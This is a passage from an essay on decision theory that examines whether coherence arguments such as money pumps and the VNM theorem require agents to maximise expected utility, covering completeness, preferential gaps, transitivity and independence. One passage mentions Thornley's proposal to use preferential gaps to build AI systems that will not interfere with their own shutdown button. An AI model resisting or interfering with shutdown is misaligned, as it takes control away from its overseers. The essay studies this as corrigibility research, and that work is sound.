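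But many of those gambles may make no sense. Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes preferences over arbitrary lotteries, which can be ill-defined if people may care about anything at all. Suppose the officer values saving 60 people *without leaving anyone's life to chance*. The theorem's proof requires him to compare prospects that give this outcome with probability 0.5 and everyone's death otherwise. No such prospect is possible, because it would leave their lives to chance. If he has no preferences about impossible prospects, he violates completeness, but this need not show up in any choice he could face.

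Money pumps have the same problem. They require the agent to meet the same outcome at several points in a series of choices, which may be impossible if the outcome includes the choices that led to it. So very detailed outcomes harm Fallenstein's case both by making it easier to describe any agent as maximising expected utility and by weakening the argument that it must.

Schwarz suggests avoiding the problem by testing decision rules on someone who cares only about money. If a rule leads this person to lose money they could have kept, it is a bad rule for them, and he assumes that a correct rule must work for everyone. He thinks expected utility maximisation is probably the simplest general rule that passes, though he admits that this step rests on plausibility. This would give people who care about fairness or integrity some reason to follow the rule, but it would not prove that they must.

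### Which differences may count?

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. By this rule, the person who switched from chocolate to vanilla because of the strawberry is inconsistent, unless there is a good reason to care about flavours one doesn't eat. Alice is probably consistent, since it is reasonable to want to make up for a lost opportunity. Shah's twitching agent is inconsistent, because there is no reason to prefer one meaningless twitch to another.

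Broome's rule restores a lot of content, but it requires a theory of what is worth caring about. Grace mentions a creature that would give fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and only ten on other days, and she regards it as consistent. To apply the rule, we would first have to decide whether anyone can reasonably care that it is Tuesday. That means judging people's ends, which was not supposed to be part of instrumental rationality.

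Fallenstein thinks that ruling out preferences in this way can be dangerous. People might reasonably have final preferences about how an AI plans, even if its planning algorithm works. For example, they might object to an AI that has planned their whole lives in detail, or one that makes its plans by running conscious simulations of people. A rule that excluded all preferences about algorithms would exclude these too.

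Yudkowsky judges agents by their own goals. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a limited budget and, by assumption, cares only about saving as many lives as possible. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one. If Robert pays for the transplant but not the machine, he fails by his own standard, because he could have saved more lives for less money.

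Robert can change the standard. If he values one child's life as much as those of five elderly people, he may give up eight elderly people to save two children, even though six fewer people survive. But his choices must still be consistent with each other. If elsewhere he twice gives up a child to save two elderly people, then overall the same number of children survive as if he had made none of these trades, but four fewer elderly people do.

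Each further distinction between outcomes makes it harder to find fault with Robert. If he treats every patient as a separate kind of good, we can object only when another affordable plan would have saved everyone he saved and somebody else as well. How much we can criticise therefore depends on what Robert says he cares about, and Yudkowsky's approach gives us no way to criticise someone who really does value each twitch for its own sake.

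It also depends on people describing their preferences correctly. Grace cares about the preferences and beliefs an agent actually has, not those an observer could invent to excuse its behaviour. She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from the outside, but only the second contains a conflict. Grace uses this difference to argue that inconsistent agents are under pressure to change.

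Her answer implies that behaviour alone can't settle whether an agent is consistent, and she admits that it isn't obvious what inside an agent corresponds to its preferences. James Dreier, whom Schwarz cites on the problem of ill-defined lotteries, sees a similar limit even with people. Someone might choose X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, but Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y are never exactly the same option. Dreier proposes asking people whether they were making such distinctions when they chose. If they weren't, they can't appeal to those distinctions afterwards to defend their choices.

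A more drastic approach is to ignore the past and let agents care only about the state of the world after they have acted. The behaviour of Omohundro's passenger then can't be justified, because he ends the day where he began, but poorer. Shah's function is also ruled out, because it values actions in light of what came before. But "state" has to be defined fairly coarsely, because a complete snapshot of the world at midnight includes the taxi receipts, and someone could have a final preference for a world that contains them.

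Even coarse states exclude too much. Suppose each day at home is worth 3 and each day in Paris is worth 5, whatever happened the day before. Over 30 days, of which d are in Paris, the total is

5d + 3(30 − d) = 90 + 2d

and the traveller should never come home. If a day in Paris is worth 2 instead, the total is 90 − d, and the traveller should never go. With fixed daily values there is no reason to pay for a return trip, so this restriction condemns ordinary tourists along with Omohundro's passenger. If only the final state counts, it makes no difference whether the people in it suffered on the way there, or whether anyone kept a promise.

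This restriction came up in a 2025 discussion of *Foom & Doom 2*, a post about AI safety by Steven Byrnes. Byrnes lists "consequentialist preferences", meaning preferences about the state of the world after a decision, among his apparent disagreements with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to have only such preferences. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky usually states what the agents in his examples care about, as he does with Robert, and doesn't claim to derive it. The commenter added that Yudkowsky even allows people to value a feeling of certainty while they decide, and only warns them that if lives are at stake, they are putting the feeling above the lives. Byrnes was not convinced, but he added a caveat.

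Another commenter thought that smart AIs would have utilities over the whole course of the world, but that it isn't enough to say such preferences are possible. Someone has to write the function down, including how it trades one concern off against another, and it may be very complicated. A designer can't avoid the trade-offs by having an AI use different utility functions in different situations, because while the AI is using one function, it has a reason to rewrite its code so that it never switches to another.

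Byrnes agreed that a utility function can include any concern, and that it implies nothing about behaviour without further assumptions. Neither he nor his critics argued that consistency requires an agent to care only about future states. Determining whether a particular agent does so would require evidence about how it came to have its goals.

Fallenstein's requirement is weaker than any of these. The human can put anything into the outcomes, including history, but must write the genie's formula in advance, so they can't add a distinction later to excuse a particular choice. In principle the formula could be Shah's function, but then the human would already have to know what the genie should do after every history. With two possible observations at each of 100 moments, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, complete sequences of observations, and an arbitrary policy could need a separate entry for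 each. But some pointless policies, such as "always stay still", are much shorter, so writing the formula in advance doesn't guarantee a sensible goal.

It does prevent the officer from claiming at 12:01 that only the number of survivors matters while also using his earlier choice as an excuse. If sticking to a plan matters to him for its own sake, he has to say how much risk to the people on the ship he would accept for it.

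## Must every pair of prospects be ranked?

A formula for Fallenstein's genie has to put all prospects in order. It fails if it ranks some of them in a circle or leaves any pair unranked. Money pumps are a good argument against circular rankings but a weaker one against unranked pairs.

### Going round in circles

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines that he prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza, and he pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Before it arrives, the seller offers him a free switch to onion and then another to mushroom, and he accepts both. He ends up with the slice he was going to get anyway, but he has lost a penny.

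For this to work, he has to care about the penny and prefer pineapple to mushroom strongly enough to pay one. Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who doubts this should imagine a stronger preference, such as not wanting their house to burn down. The penny can also stand for the time he wasted. His tastes must stay the same throughout, and having the mushroom slice at the end must be the same outcome as having it at the start. Schwarz warns that this last condition may not hold if people care about the choices they have made.

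He also has to be short-sighted. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post about Gustafsson's book, objects that someone who falls for the standard pump must believe each choice is the last they will ever make. Suppose instead that Yudkowsky knows all three offers in advance. He can predict that if he accepts the onion, he will then swap it for mushroom. He prefers pineapple to mushroom, so he refuses the onion and keeps the pineapple. He has paid a penny for a slice he prefers to the original, so he hasn't been exploited.

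Gustafsson agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump, but in *Money-Pump Arguments* he rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. Yudkowsky again starts with mushroom. The seller first asks him to pay a penny to keep it, which would end the offers. If he refuses, he can swap mushroom for onion, which would also end the offers. If he refuses that too, he can swap mushroom for pineapple.

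At the last offer he would take the pineapple, because he prefers it to mushroom. So at the second offer he is choosing between onion and pineapple, and he would take the onion. So at the first offer he is choosing between ending up with onion and paying a penny to end up with mushroom. He prefers mushroom to onion by more than a penny, so he pays, although he could have kept the mushroom for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson also describes a longer series of offers in which someone with circular preferences pays over a million dollars in this way.

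We can object to circular preferences even without a seller to exploit them. If all three slices are available, Yudkowsky will prefer another slice to whichever one he takes. The genie would face the same problem, since it chooses once from all the available plans. If we put the three toppings at the corners of a triangle and draw an arrow along each side towards the preferred topping, the arrows form a loop. No single direction agrees with all three arrows, so avoiding such cycles does seem to be part of what "consistent direction" means.

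Transitivity requires a little more, because it also covers ties. Suppose someone is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, but strictly prefers Z to X. If they take each offer as it comes, a seller can still exploit them. They will swap Z for Y plus a small bonus, and then Y for X plus another. If the bonuses were small enough, they will then pay more than the two combined to get Z back.

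But transitivity can also fail without a cycle. Someone might consider X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, while having no view about how X compares with Z. To infer transitivity from the absence of cycles, we have to assume that they can compare X and Z. If they can, and they don't consider X at least as good as Z, then they must consider Z strictly better than X, which completes a cycle.

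Gustafsson's argument for transitivity therefore assumes completeness, and so do his arguments for independence and continuity. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity. His alternative, Suzumura consistency, rules out only cycles of "at least as good as" that contain a strict preference.

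### Indifference and gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who denies that any theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses, argues that indifference is only one of two ways to lack a preference. Without this distinction, completeness can look trivial, because an agent that faces two options has to do something, and if it picks each about equally often, it seems natural to call it indifferent.

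He distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. In a preferential gap like this one, slightly improving an option need not make them prefer it.

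A gap between X and Y means that neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X holds. You can't tell from a single choice whether someone has a gap or is indifferent, because they might toss a coin in either case.

We can't always represent a lack of preference between two options by giving them the same utility. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell show this with another pizza example. A customer has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, or between anchovy and pepperoni, but prefers pepperoni to mushroom. If no preference meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the customer's preference for pepperoni.

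Completeness doesn't require anyone to have thought about every pair of options. Gustafsson compares a person's preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store the sum of every two numbers but can work it out when someone asks. On his account, people have a preference if they are disposed to rank the options when they compare them. So someone may be disposed to rank the egg and the album without ever having compared them, and a gap in their preferences may remain even after a careful comparison.

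Gaps can also arise between a certain outcome and a gamble. The economist Robert Aumann gave the example of someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if the chance of coffee is high, but prefers the lottery if it is low. In between, there may be a range of chances at which the person prefers neither, rather than one exact chance at which the two are equally good.

The proof of the VNM theorem fails when there is a range like this, because it uses completeness to match each outcome with an equally good gamble. In Denti's version of the proof, every gamble between the best and worst outcomes must be either at least as good as the outcome or no better than it. If the ranking has a gap, some gambles are neither, so the outcome may have no single utility.

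### Trading the egg for less

A money pump for gaps has only two steps. Suppose a collector owns the egg and has a gap between it and the album. A dealer offers him the album for the egg. The collector doesn't prefer the egg, so he might accept. The dealer then offers to return the egg for the album and a dollar. The collector doesn't prefer keeping the album to making this trade either, so he might accept again. He would then own the egg again but be a dollar poorer than if he had kept it.

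The collector's preferences permit these trades but don't require them, whereas Yudkowsky's preferences in the pizza pumps required each trade that cost him money. The collector could keep the egg at the first step, or keep the album at the second, without going against any preference. Gustafsson calls such a pump "non-forcing". It isn't much use to the dealer, who may end up having only exchanged an album for an egg.

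Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you previously turned down, which removes even the possibility of loss. If the collector has turned down the egg, he won't later accept the egg minus a dollar, so he keeps the album. He can follow this policy without coming to prefer the album.

Thornley argues that the policy will not require an agent to act against its preferences in any series of offers, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what offers it will receive, and can predict its own later choices and take them into account.

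Suppose the agent can either take X now or turn it down and choose between Y and Z later. If Y and Z were both worse than X, the agent would foresee this and take X. So if it turns X down, at least one of them is not worse than X. The policy could force the agent to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, and Z was worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, so the agent would have taken X.

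The argument also works with more than two later options. If a forbidden option were better than a permitted one, the permitted one would also be worse than something the agent had turned down, so the policy would have forbidden it too.

The policy is harder to apply when chance is involved. Suppose someone turns down $50 for a coin toss that pays $200 on heads and gives them a choice between $10 and $20 on tails. If the coin lands tails, both options are worse than the $50, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both.

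Sami Petersen avoids this problem in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) by comparing whole plans instead of single options. At each point the agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another still open to it. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that was worse than an alternative available earlier. When the coin lands tails, the agent takes the $20, because tossing the coin and then taking $20 was never worse than tossing it and taking $10. The rule doesn't require the agent to compare the $20 and the $50 on their own.

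Petersen distinguishes an agent whose preferences never force it into a sure loss from one that never accepts a sure loss. When there is no uncertainty, an agent can meet the first standard without foresight. It needs preferences that are consistent in Suzumura's sense and a rule that Bradley proposed, which eliminates every option worse than another, and then every option exactly as good as an eliminated one.

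Safety in the second sense is harder to achieve. Petersen proves that an agent using Bradley's rule can accept a sure loss even if it predicts its own later choices. An agent using the rule that also looks back can't, even under uncertainty and when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. So preferential gaps don't make an agent exploitable if it can remember what it has turned down.

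### Is the refused egg a sunk cost?

Gustafsson denies that a rational agent may use its memory in this way. By the time the dealer offers the egg less a dollar, the original egg is no longer available, so Gustafsson considers it a sunk cost. He is applying decision-theoretic consequentialism (unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name), the rule that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Under this rule, the collector has no reason to refuse the second trade.

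But if he makes both trades, he has knowingly paid for something he could have kept for free, which Gustafsson considers irrational. The second trade was acceptable, so the fault must lie in the first. This assumes that a series of choices is irrational only if one of the choices is, or if the agent's beliefs or preferences are. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that a series can be irrational even when none of these are. Gustafsson replies that nobody makes a whole series of choices at once, so a requirement that never rules out any single choice can't guide anyone away from completing the series.

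He then argues that the first trade must be irrational whatever the collector goes on to do, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what actually happens later. So the collector should keep the egg. This precaution protects him from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson has a longer one that exploits it. The collector again starts with the egg, and knows that the dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as he accepts one:

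1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Suppose the gap in his preferences is wide enough that none of these small payments makes him prefer either the egg or the album. If he refuses them all, he keeps the egg for nothing.

At the fourth offer he might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving him with the album less $1, and at best gets him the egg, which he doesn't prefer to the album. So he would accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, his choice is then between the egg less $2 and the album, and again he might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a loss of $2, and at best gets him the album, which he doesn't prefer to the egg less $1. So he pays the dollar. This time the pump is forcing, because Gustafsson's principles require each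 choice.

Thornley's policy removes both risks that make the collector cautious. He won't accept the album less a dollar if he has already refused the album, and he won't pay $2 if he has already refused to pay $1. He can turn down the first offer knowing he will end up with the egg or the album and will have paid nothing.

As worded, though, the policy has a small loophole. The collector has no preference between the album and the egg less $1, so if he is sure he will otherwise end up with the album, he could pay the dollar at the first offer, before he has turned anything down. Petersen's rule closes the loophole, because paying the dollar is worse from the start than refusing every offer.

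Gustafsson's argument for completeness therefore depends on decision-theoretic consequentialism. Calling the refused egg a sunk cost isn't enough to establish that rule. People who continue a failing project because of what they have already spent are making a mistake, since they would now do better to stop. But the collector who keeps the album isn't giving up anything he prefers. He uses the past only to choose between options that his preferences leave open, and doing so saves him a dollar.

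The two sides also have different burdens of proof. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires completeness, so he needs each of his principles to be a requirement of rationality. Thornley is mainly interested in whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences, so he only needs to show that an agent with incomplete preferences can adopt such a policy and has a good reason to do so.

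### A range of directions

A preference relation with gaps can still have a great deal of structure. Denti credits Aumann with the first theory of expected utility without completeness, in 1962, and describes a later result by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004). They represent an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every utility function in the set.

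If the functions disagree about two prospects, there is a gap.

Suppose a new coastguard officer can't decide between two views of the rescue. On the first, u, saving all 100 people is worth 1, saving 60 is worth 0.7 and saving nobody is worth 0. On the second, v, the values are 1, 0.2 and 0, because leaving 40 people behind seems almost as bad as losing everyone. He compares the cautious plan with two others. The even gamble has a 0.5 chance of saving all 100 and otherwise saves nobody. The careless plan is like the cautious one, except that it has a 0.05 chance of saving nobody.

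| Plan | Chances of saving 100, 60 and 0 | Expected u | Expected v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (0, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Even gamble | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Careless | (0, 0.95, 0.05) | 0.665 | 0.19 |

The cautious plan is better than the careless one on both views, so the officer prefers it. But the cautious plan is better than the even gamble on u and worse on v, so he has a gap between them. The gap would remain if the gamble's chance of success rose to 0.55, and it covers every chance between 0.2 and 0.7. He prefers the gamble if its chance of success is 0.7 or higher, and the cautious plan if it is 0.2 or lower.

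His preferences satisfy transitivity and independence because each function's ranking does. Continuity needs a slightly different form. When the gamble's chance of success is exactly 0.7, u rates it equal to the cautious plan and v favours it, so he prefers the gamble. But the slightest reduction in that chance makes u favour the cautious plan, which leaves the two options unranked.

In the triangle of prospects, the arrow for u is (0.433, 0.133, −0.567), as before, and the arrow for v is (0.6, −0.2, −0.4). When the triangle is drawn with equal sides, these arrows are about 32 degrees apart. Any weighted average of u and v has an arrow between them, so the officer has a range of directions instead of a single one. If both functions favour a prospect, so does every such average.

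From a point inside the triangle, he considers a move an improvement if it goes forward along at least one arrow and backward along neither. Such moves cover an angle of about 148 degrees, and the moves that make things worse cover an equal angle on the opposite side. Between them are two wedges of about 32 degrees each, where a move goes forward along one arrow and backward along the other. An agent with complete preferences has only a line of indifference in place of these wedges.

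Even without completeness, the requirement that only probabilities matter can rule out some choices. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two boxes will contain the Fabergé egg and which the wedding album, and then adds a dollar to the left-hand box. The requirement rules out choosing the right-hand box, because both boxes offer the same chances of the egg and the album, and the left-hand box also contains a dollar. This is so even though, however the coin landed, the collector has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, since adding a dollar to either item doesn't make him prefer it to the other.

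Francis and Gustafsson argue against this in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. The left-hand box offers an even chance of the egg or the album, each with an extra dollar, and the right-hand box offers the same chances without the dollar. They think the collector must prefer the left-hand box. A set of utility functions supports the same preference, since every function that values the dollar rates that box higher. Fallenstein should agree, because in her view the collector can rely only on the probabilities.

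### Does consistent steering need a memory?

The triangle also shows how the two-step money pump works. Suppose the officer starts with the cautious plan, switches to the even gamble, and then to the careless plan. The first switch lowers his expected utility by 0.2 on u and raises it by 0.3 on v. The second raises it by 0.165 on u and lowers it by 0.31 on v. In neither switch does he prefer the plan he gives up. But together the switches lower his expected utility by 0.035 on u and 0.01 on v, so he ends up with a plan he likes less than the one he started with.

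If an agent has only one direction and no step takes it backwards, the whole journey can't take it backwards either, so the agent never needs to know how it reached its present position. An agent with a range of directions does need to know this, unless it fixes the whole route in advance.

Fallenstein had a similar worry about the officer who left the bold plan in place at 12:01 because of a choice he had had at 11:59. But that officer acted against his preference at 12:01, since he would have changed the plan if he had come on duty at noon. The collector's preferences are the same whatever he has turned down, and he never acts against them. A colleague with the same preferences who had never been offered the egg could either accept the egg less a dollar or keep the album, so she wouldn't think he was making a mistake by keeping it.

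Still, they could do badly if they took turns. Suppose he swaps the egg for the album and goes home. She takes over without knowing about the swap, and pays a dollar to trade the album back for the egg. They have identical preferences and neither has acted against them, yet together they have lost a dollar. If they had been exactly indifferent between the egg and the album, she would have refused the trade, because losing even one dollar would have made her prefer the album. Agents with gaps in their preferences therefore have to keep a record of what has happened or agree on a plan, whereas agents with complete preferences can take over from one another without either.

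Gaps also weaken the rule that an extra option shouldn't change the agent's choice among the others. The collector might take the egg when offered the egg or the album. If he is also offered the egg with a dollar, he might take the album instead, because the plain egg is worse than the egg with a dollar, and he has no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album. Fallenstein's rule would forbid this switch if his first choice had expressed a preference, but he had no preference between the plain egg and the album.

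Perhaps an agent that follows through on its plans will in effect acquire complete preferences, as Wentworth argues in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. On his account, the agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The question matters to both Wentworth and Thornley because Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps to design AI systems that won't interfere with their own shutdown button. Wentworth thinks the agent's actual behaviour matters for this purpose, not which other plans it would have found acceptable.

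Petersen replies that following a plan doesn't reveal a preference for it. If the collector chooses the album over the egg plus a dollar, he might choose the other way if offered the same choice again, so he doesn't strictly prefer the album. He isn't indifferent between them either, because he would then have to prefer the album to the plain egg, and he doesn't.

Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which one it will reach, but that doesn't show it had to go that way. Options the agent had never considered are a harder case, because it couldn't have included them in its plan. Petersen shows that they can make the agent behave as if it ranked some of the options it couldn't compare before, but that the number of mutually incomparable options limits this effect.

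Both of them can be right about the steering. Someone watching the agent carry out its plan may see it heading in one direction. But its preferences did not determine that direction, and another agent with the same preferences could have set off in a different one.

Fallenstein can insist that a "consistent direction" must rank every pair of prospects, in which case it includes completeness by definition. If consistency only requires never choosing a plan when a better one is available, completeness is an extra assumption. It is useful to agents that decide one step at a time, forget what they have turned down or hand decisions over to others. Her genie does none of these things, because it chooses once, among whole plans. The human could give it both u and v, tell it to reject any plan if another scores higher on one and no lower on the other, and let it pick any of the plans that remain.

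## Must preferences be linear in probability?

An agent can rank every pair of prospects without maximising expected utility. An expected utility maximiser places the same value on moving one percentage point of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whether this raises the chance of the better outcome from 0 to 1 per cent or from 99 to 100. Many people would pay more for the last point than for any of the others, because it makes the better outcome certain.

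Fallenstein rules out nonlinear preferences by assuming that only the probabilities of outcomes matter and that preferences satisfy independence. An agent can satisfy the first assumption and still care especially about certainty, so the case for linear preferences depends on independence.

### Only the probabilities matter

Fallenstein warns that the first premise is "not at all a mild assumption". In *On expected utility* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example that seems to refute it. You have just eaten a sandwich that has a 50 per cent chance of containing deadly poison. One bet pays $10 million if the sandwich was poisoned, and another pays $10 million if it wasn't. Both offer an even chance of $10 million, but you should obviously take the second, because you can't spend the money if you are dead.

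The example works only if outcomes include nothing but money. If they also include whether you survive, the first bet leaves you either rich and dead or poor and alive, and the second leaves you either poor and dead or rich and alive, all with equal probability. These are different prospects, and you may prefer one to the other. So the premise is plausible only if outcomes include everything the agent cares about, as Fallenstein's do.

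Fallenstein also relies on her readers being Bayesians, who accept that a probability captures everything relevant about how likely an outcome is. In Daniel Ellsberg's example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win a prize for drawing red than the same prize for drawing black. But if they have no reason to expect more balls of one unknown colour than the other, each of the three colours has a probability of one third. Her premise then requires them to be indifferent between the two bets, unless they care about knowing the odds for its own sake.

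The premise does not restrict how an agent uses probabilities. The pessimistic officer who judges every prospect by its worst possible outcome satisfies the premise, because he needs to know only which outcomes have a probability above zero.

### A bet with Omega

Fallenstein introduces independence with a bet offered by Omega, a powerful being that appears in many LessWrong thought experiments. Next Saturday Omega will toss a fair coin, and you must bet on heads or tails in advance. You win $10,000 if you correctly bet on heads, $100 if you correctly bet on tails, and $1 if you are wrong. Heads is clearly the better bet.

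But there is a 3 per cent chance that Omega has been called away since it posted the invitation. In that case it will cancel the game and probably send you a rare science fiction book, worth about $55 to $70, when it returns. If we treat the book as certain when the game is cancelled, betting on heads gives you a 48.5 per cent chance of $10,000, a 48.5 per cent chance of $1 and a 3 per cent chance of the book. Betting on tails gives you the same chances, but with $100 in place of $10,000. These prospects differ from the ones you compared before, so the premise that only probabilities matter doesn't determine how you should rank them.

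Fallenstein reasons that if Omega is still there, heads is better, and if it has left, your bet makes no difference. Your bet also can't affect whether Omega leaves. So you should still bet on heads.

This is hard to dispute, but we can reach the same conclusion without independence. A weaker principle, stochastic dominance, requires only that a prospect gets better when some of its probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one. Betting on heads instead of tails just moves 48.5 per cent of the probability from $100 to $10,000. Many people who reject independence accept stochastic dominance, so they would bet on heads too. To tell the two principles apart, we need a choice between a safer option and a riskier one.

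Fallenstein also compares independence with a rule about evidence. Suppose a Bayesian does an experiment with two possible results to find out whether someone is a witch. If one result would make them more confident that she is, the other must make them less confident. If the other would leave their confidence unchanged, they should already be more confident than they are. Fallenstein suggests that independence is the same rule applied to actions. If one result would make an action seem more attractive, and the other would make it seem no less attractive, you should already find it more attractive.

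The rule about evidence follows from the laws of probability, because your present confidence is an average of what it would be after each result:

P(witch) = P(E) × P(witch | E) + P(not E) × P(witch | not E)

Suppose a positive result has a probability of 0.4 and would raise your confidence to 0.6, while a negative result would leave it at 0.3. Your confidence now should be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, so you have made a mistake if it is 0.3.

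The attractiveness of an action doesn't have to be a probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. It is if you care only about whether one thing happens, such as whether all 100 people on a ship survive, because the best action is then the one that makes this most likely. But if saving 60 of them also counts for something, an action no longer has a single probability of success. The proof of the VNM theorem constructs one by replacing the middle outcome with an equally attractive gamble between saving everyone and saving no one, and it uses independence to justify the replacement.

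The analogy therefore restates independence in an appealing form but gives no separate reason to accept it. Fallenstein presents the two as equivalent and says the rule seems solid to her, but does not claim to derive it from the rule about evidence.

### The parent's coin

A common objection to independence involves a parent with two children and one car to give away. The parent is indifferent between giving it to the older child and giving it to the younger, but would rather toss a coin than choose. Independence seems to forbid this preference, because if the two gifts are equally good, replacing one with the other in half the cases should make no difference, and the toss should be exactly as good as either gift.

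Fallenstein replies with a different method. The parent could ask the children's old kindergarten teacher which child was better behaved, but she is crazy and equally likely to name either. Asking her and tossing the coin both give each child a 50 per cent chance of the car. If the parent still isn't indifferent between the two methods, they should already have rejected the premise that only probabilities matter, so their complaint isn't about independence.

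Her own solution is to include the method in the outcome. Whichever child gets the car, getting it because of a coin toss can be worth 1 and getting it because the parent chose that child only 0.8. The toss is then worth more than choosing. Independence doesn't constrain this preference, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the two outcomes the parent could have chosen.

She does not let the parent value the 50 per cent chance itself as a feature of the world. For her, probabilities are degrees of belief, so the nearest fact about the world is that the *parent* thought each child had an even chance. A parent could steer towards that, but asking the teacher would achieve it just as well, so the parent probably wanted something else. Philosophers who believe in objective chances could answer that a fair toss really does give each child something.

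Some parents might be indifferent between the coin and the teacher, and want only to give both children a chance. They accept that only probabilities matter, and their preferences really do violate independence. Scott Garrabrant, who has written a series of LessWrong posts on what he calls geometric rationality, defends a rule that allows this. His agents can have several utility functions at once, each with a weight. They work out the expected utility of a prospect on each function, and then combine the results by multiplying instead of adding. With two functions of equal weight, the value of a prospect is

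V(X) = √(EU₁(X) × EU₂(X))

Let the first function be 1 if the older child gets the car and 0 otherwise, and let the second do the same for the younger child. If the older child has a chance p of getting the car, the prospect is worth √(p(1 − p)). This is 0 if the parent chooses one child outright, 0.49 if one child has a 60 per cent chance, and 0.5 if the chances are equal. An ordinary average of the two functions would be 0.5 for every value of p, so it couldn't represent a preference for giving both children a chance.

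Multiplying also means the parent doesn't have to decide how one child's units compare with the other's, because doubling all the utilities on one function multiplies the value of every prospect by √2 and leaves the ranking unchanged. But adding a constant to one function can change the ranking, so each function needs a meaningful zero, which VNM utilities don't have.

Geometric averaging doesn't always conflict with independence. Suppose an agent has one utility function with only positive values, and averages it geometrically over outcomes, using their probabilities as weights. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the agent ranks prospects by the expected logarithm of its utility, so it maximises the expectation of a different utility function. Garrabrant's rule violates independence because it first takes the ordinary average of each utility function over outcomes,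 then averages the results geometrically.

### Allais's lottery tickets

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. He asked people to make two choices. The first was between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second was between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, with both gambles paying nothing otherwise.

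Most people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes how someone might arrive at these preferences. In the first choice, the chance of $5 million isn't worth the risk of ending up with nothing when they could have a guaranteed million. In the second, they may well end up with nothing either way, so they might as well accept slightly worse odds for a much larger prize.

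The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), sets out the choices as prizes on 100 lottery tickets, one of which will be drawn at random:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 11 per cent chance | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
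| 10 per cent chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

In each choice, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option you take. The other 11 tickets offer the same alternatives in both choices. Under independence, the 89 tickets shouldn't affect your preference, so you should take the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

No utility function can fit the popular answers. Let nothing have a utility of 0, and let a and b be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. Preferring the certain million requires

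a > 0.89a + 0.10b, and therefore 0.11a > 0.10b.

Preferring the 10 per cent chance of $5 million requires 0.10b > 0.11a, which is the opposite.

One can try to remove the conflict by counting disappointment as part of the outcome. Suppose $1 million is worth 1, $5 million is worth 2, and nothing is worth 0, but ending up with nothing after turning down a guaranteed $1 million is worth −10. The gamble is then worth 0.89 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.99, just less than the guaranteed $1 million. The 10 per cent chance of $5 million is still better than the 11 per cent chance of $1 million, by 0.20 to 0.11. Carlsmith doesn't find Allais's choices very worrying, especially once outcomes include such feelings.

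But this doesn't help someone who feels no disappointment. Thoma points out that someone could care only about money and still make both of the popular choices. The money could also go to a charity, and the person choosing might never find out how much it received. If they still want the charity to have a guaranteed million in the first choice, it is hard to explain this by fear of regret.

### Giving safety extra weight

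The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. The theory represents a risk-averse person as someone who values each further gain less than the last. Buchak objects that someone may value every gain equally and still want to be sure of getting something.

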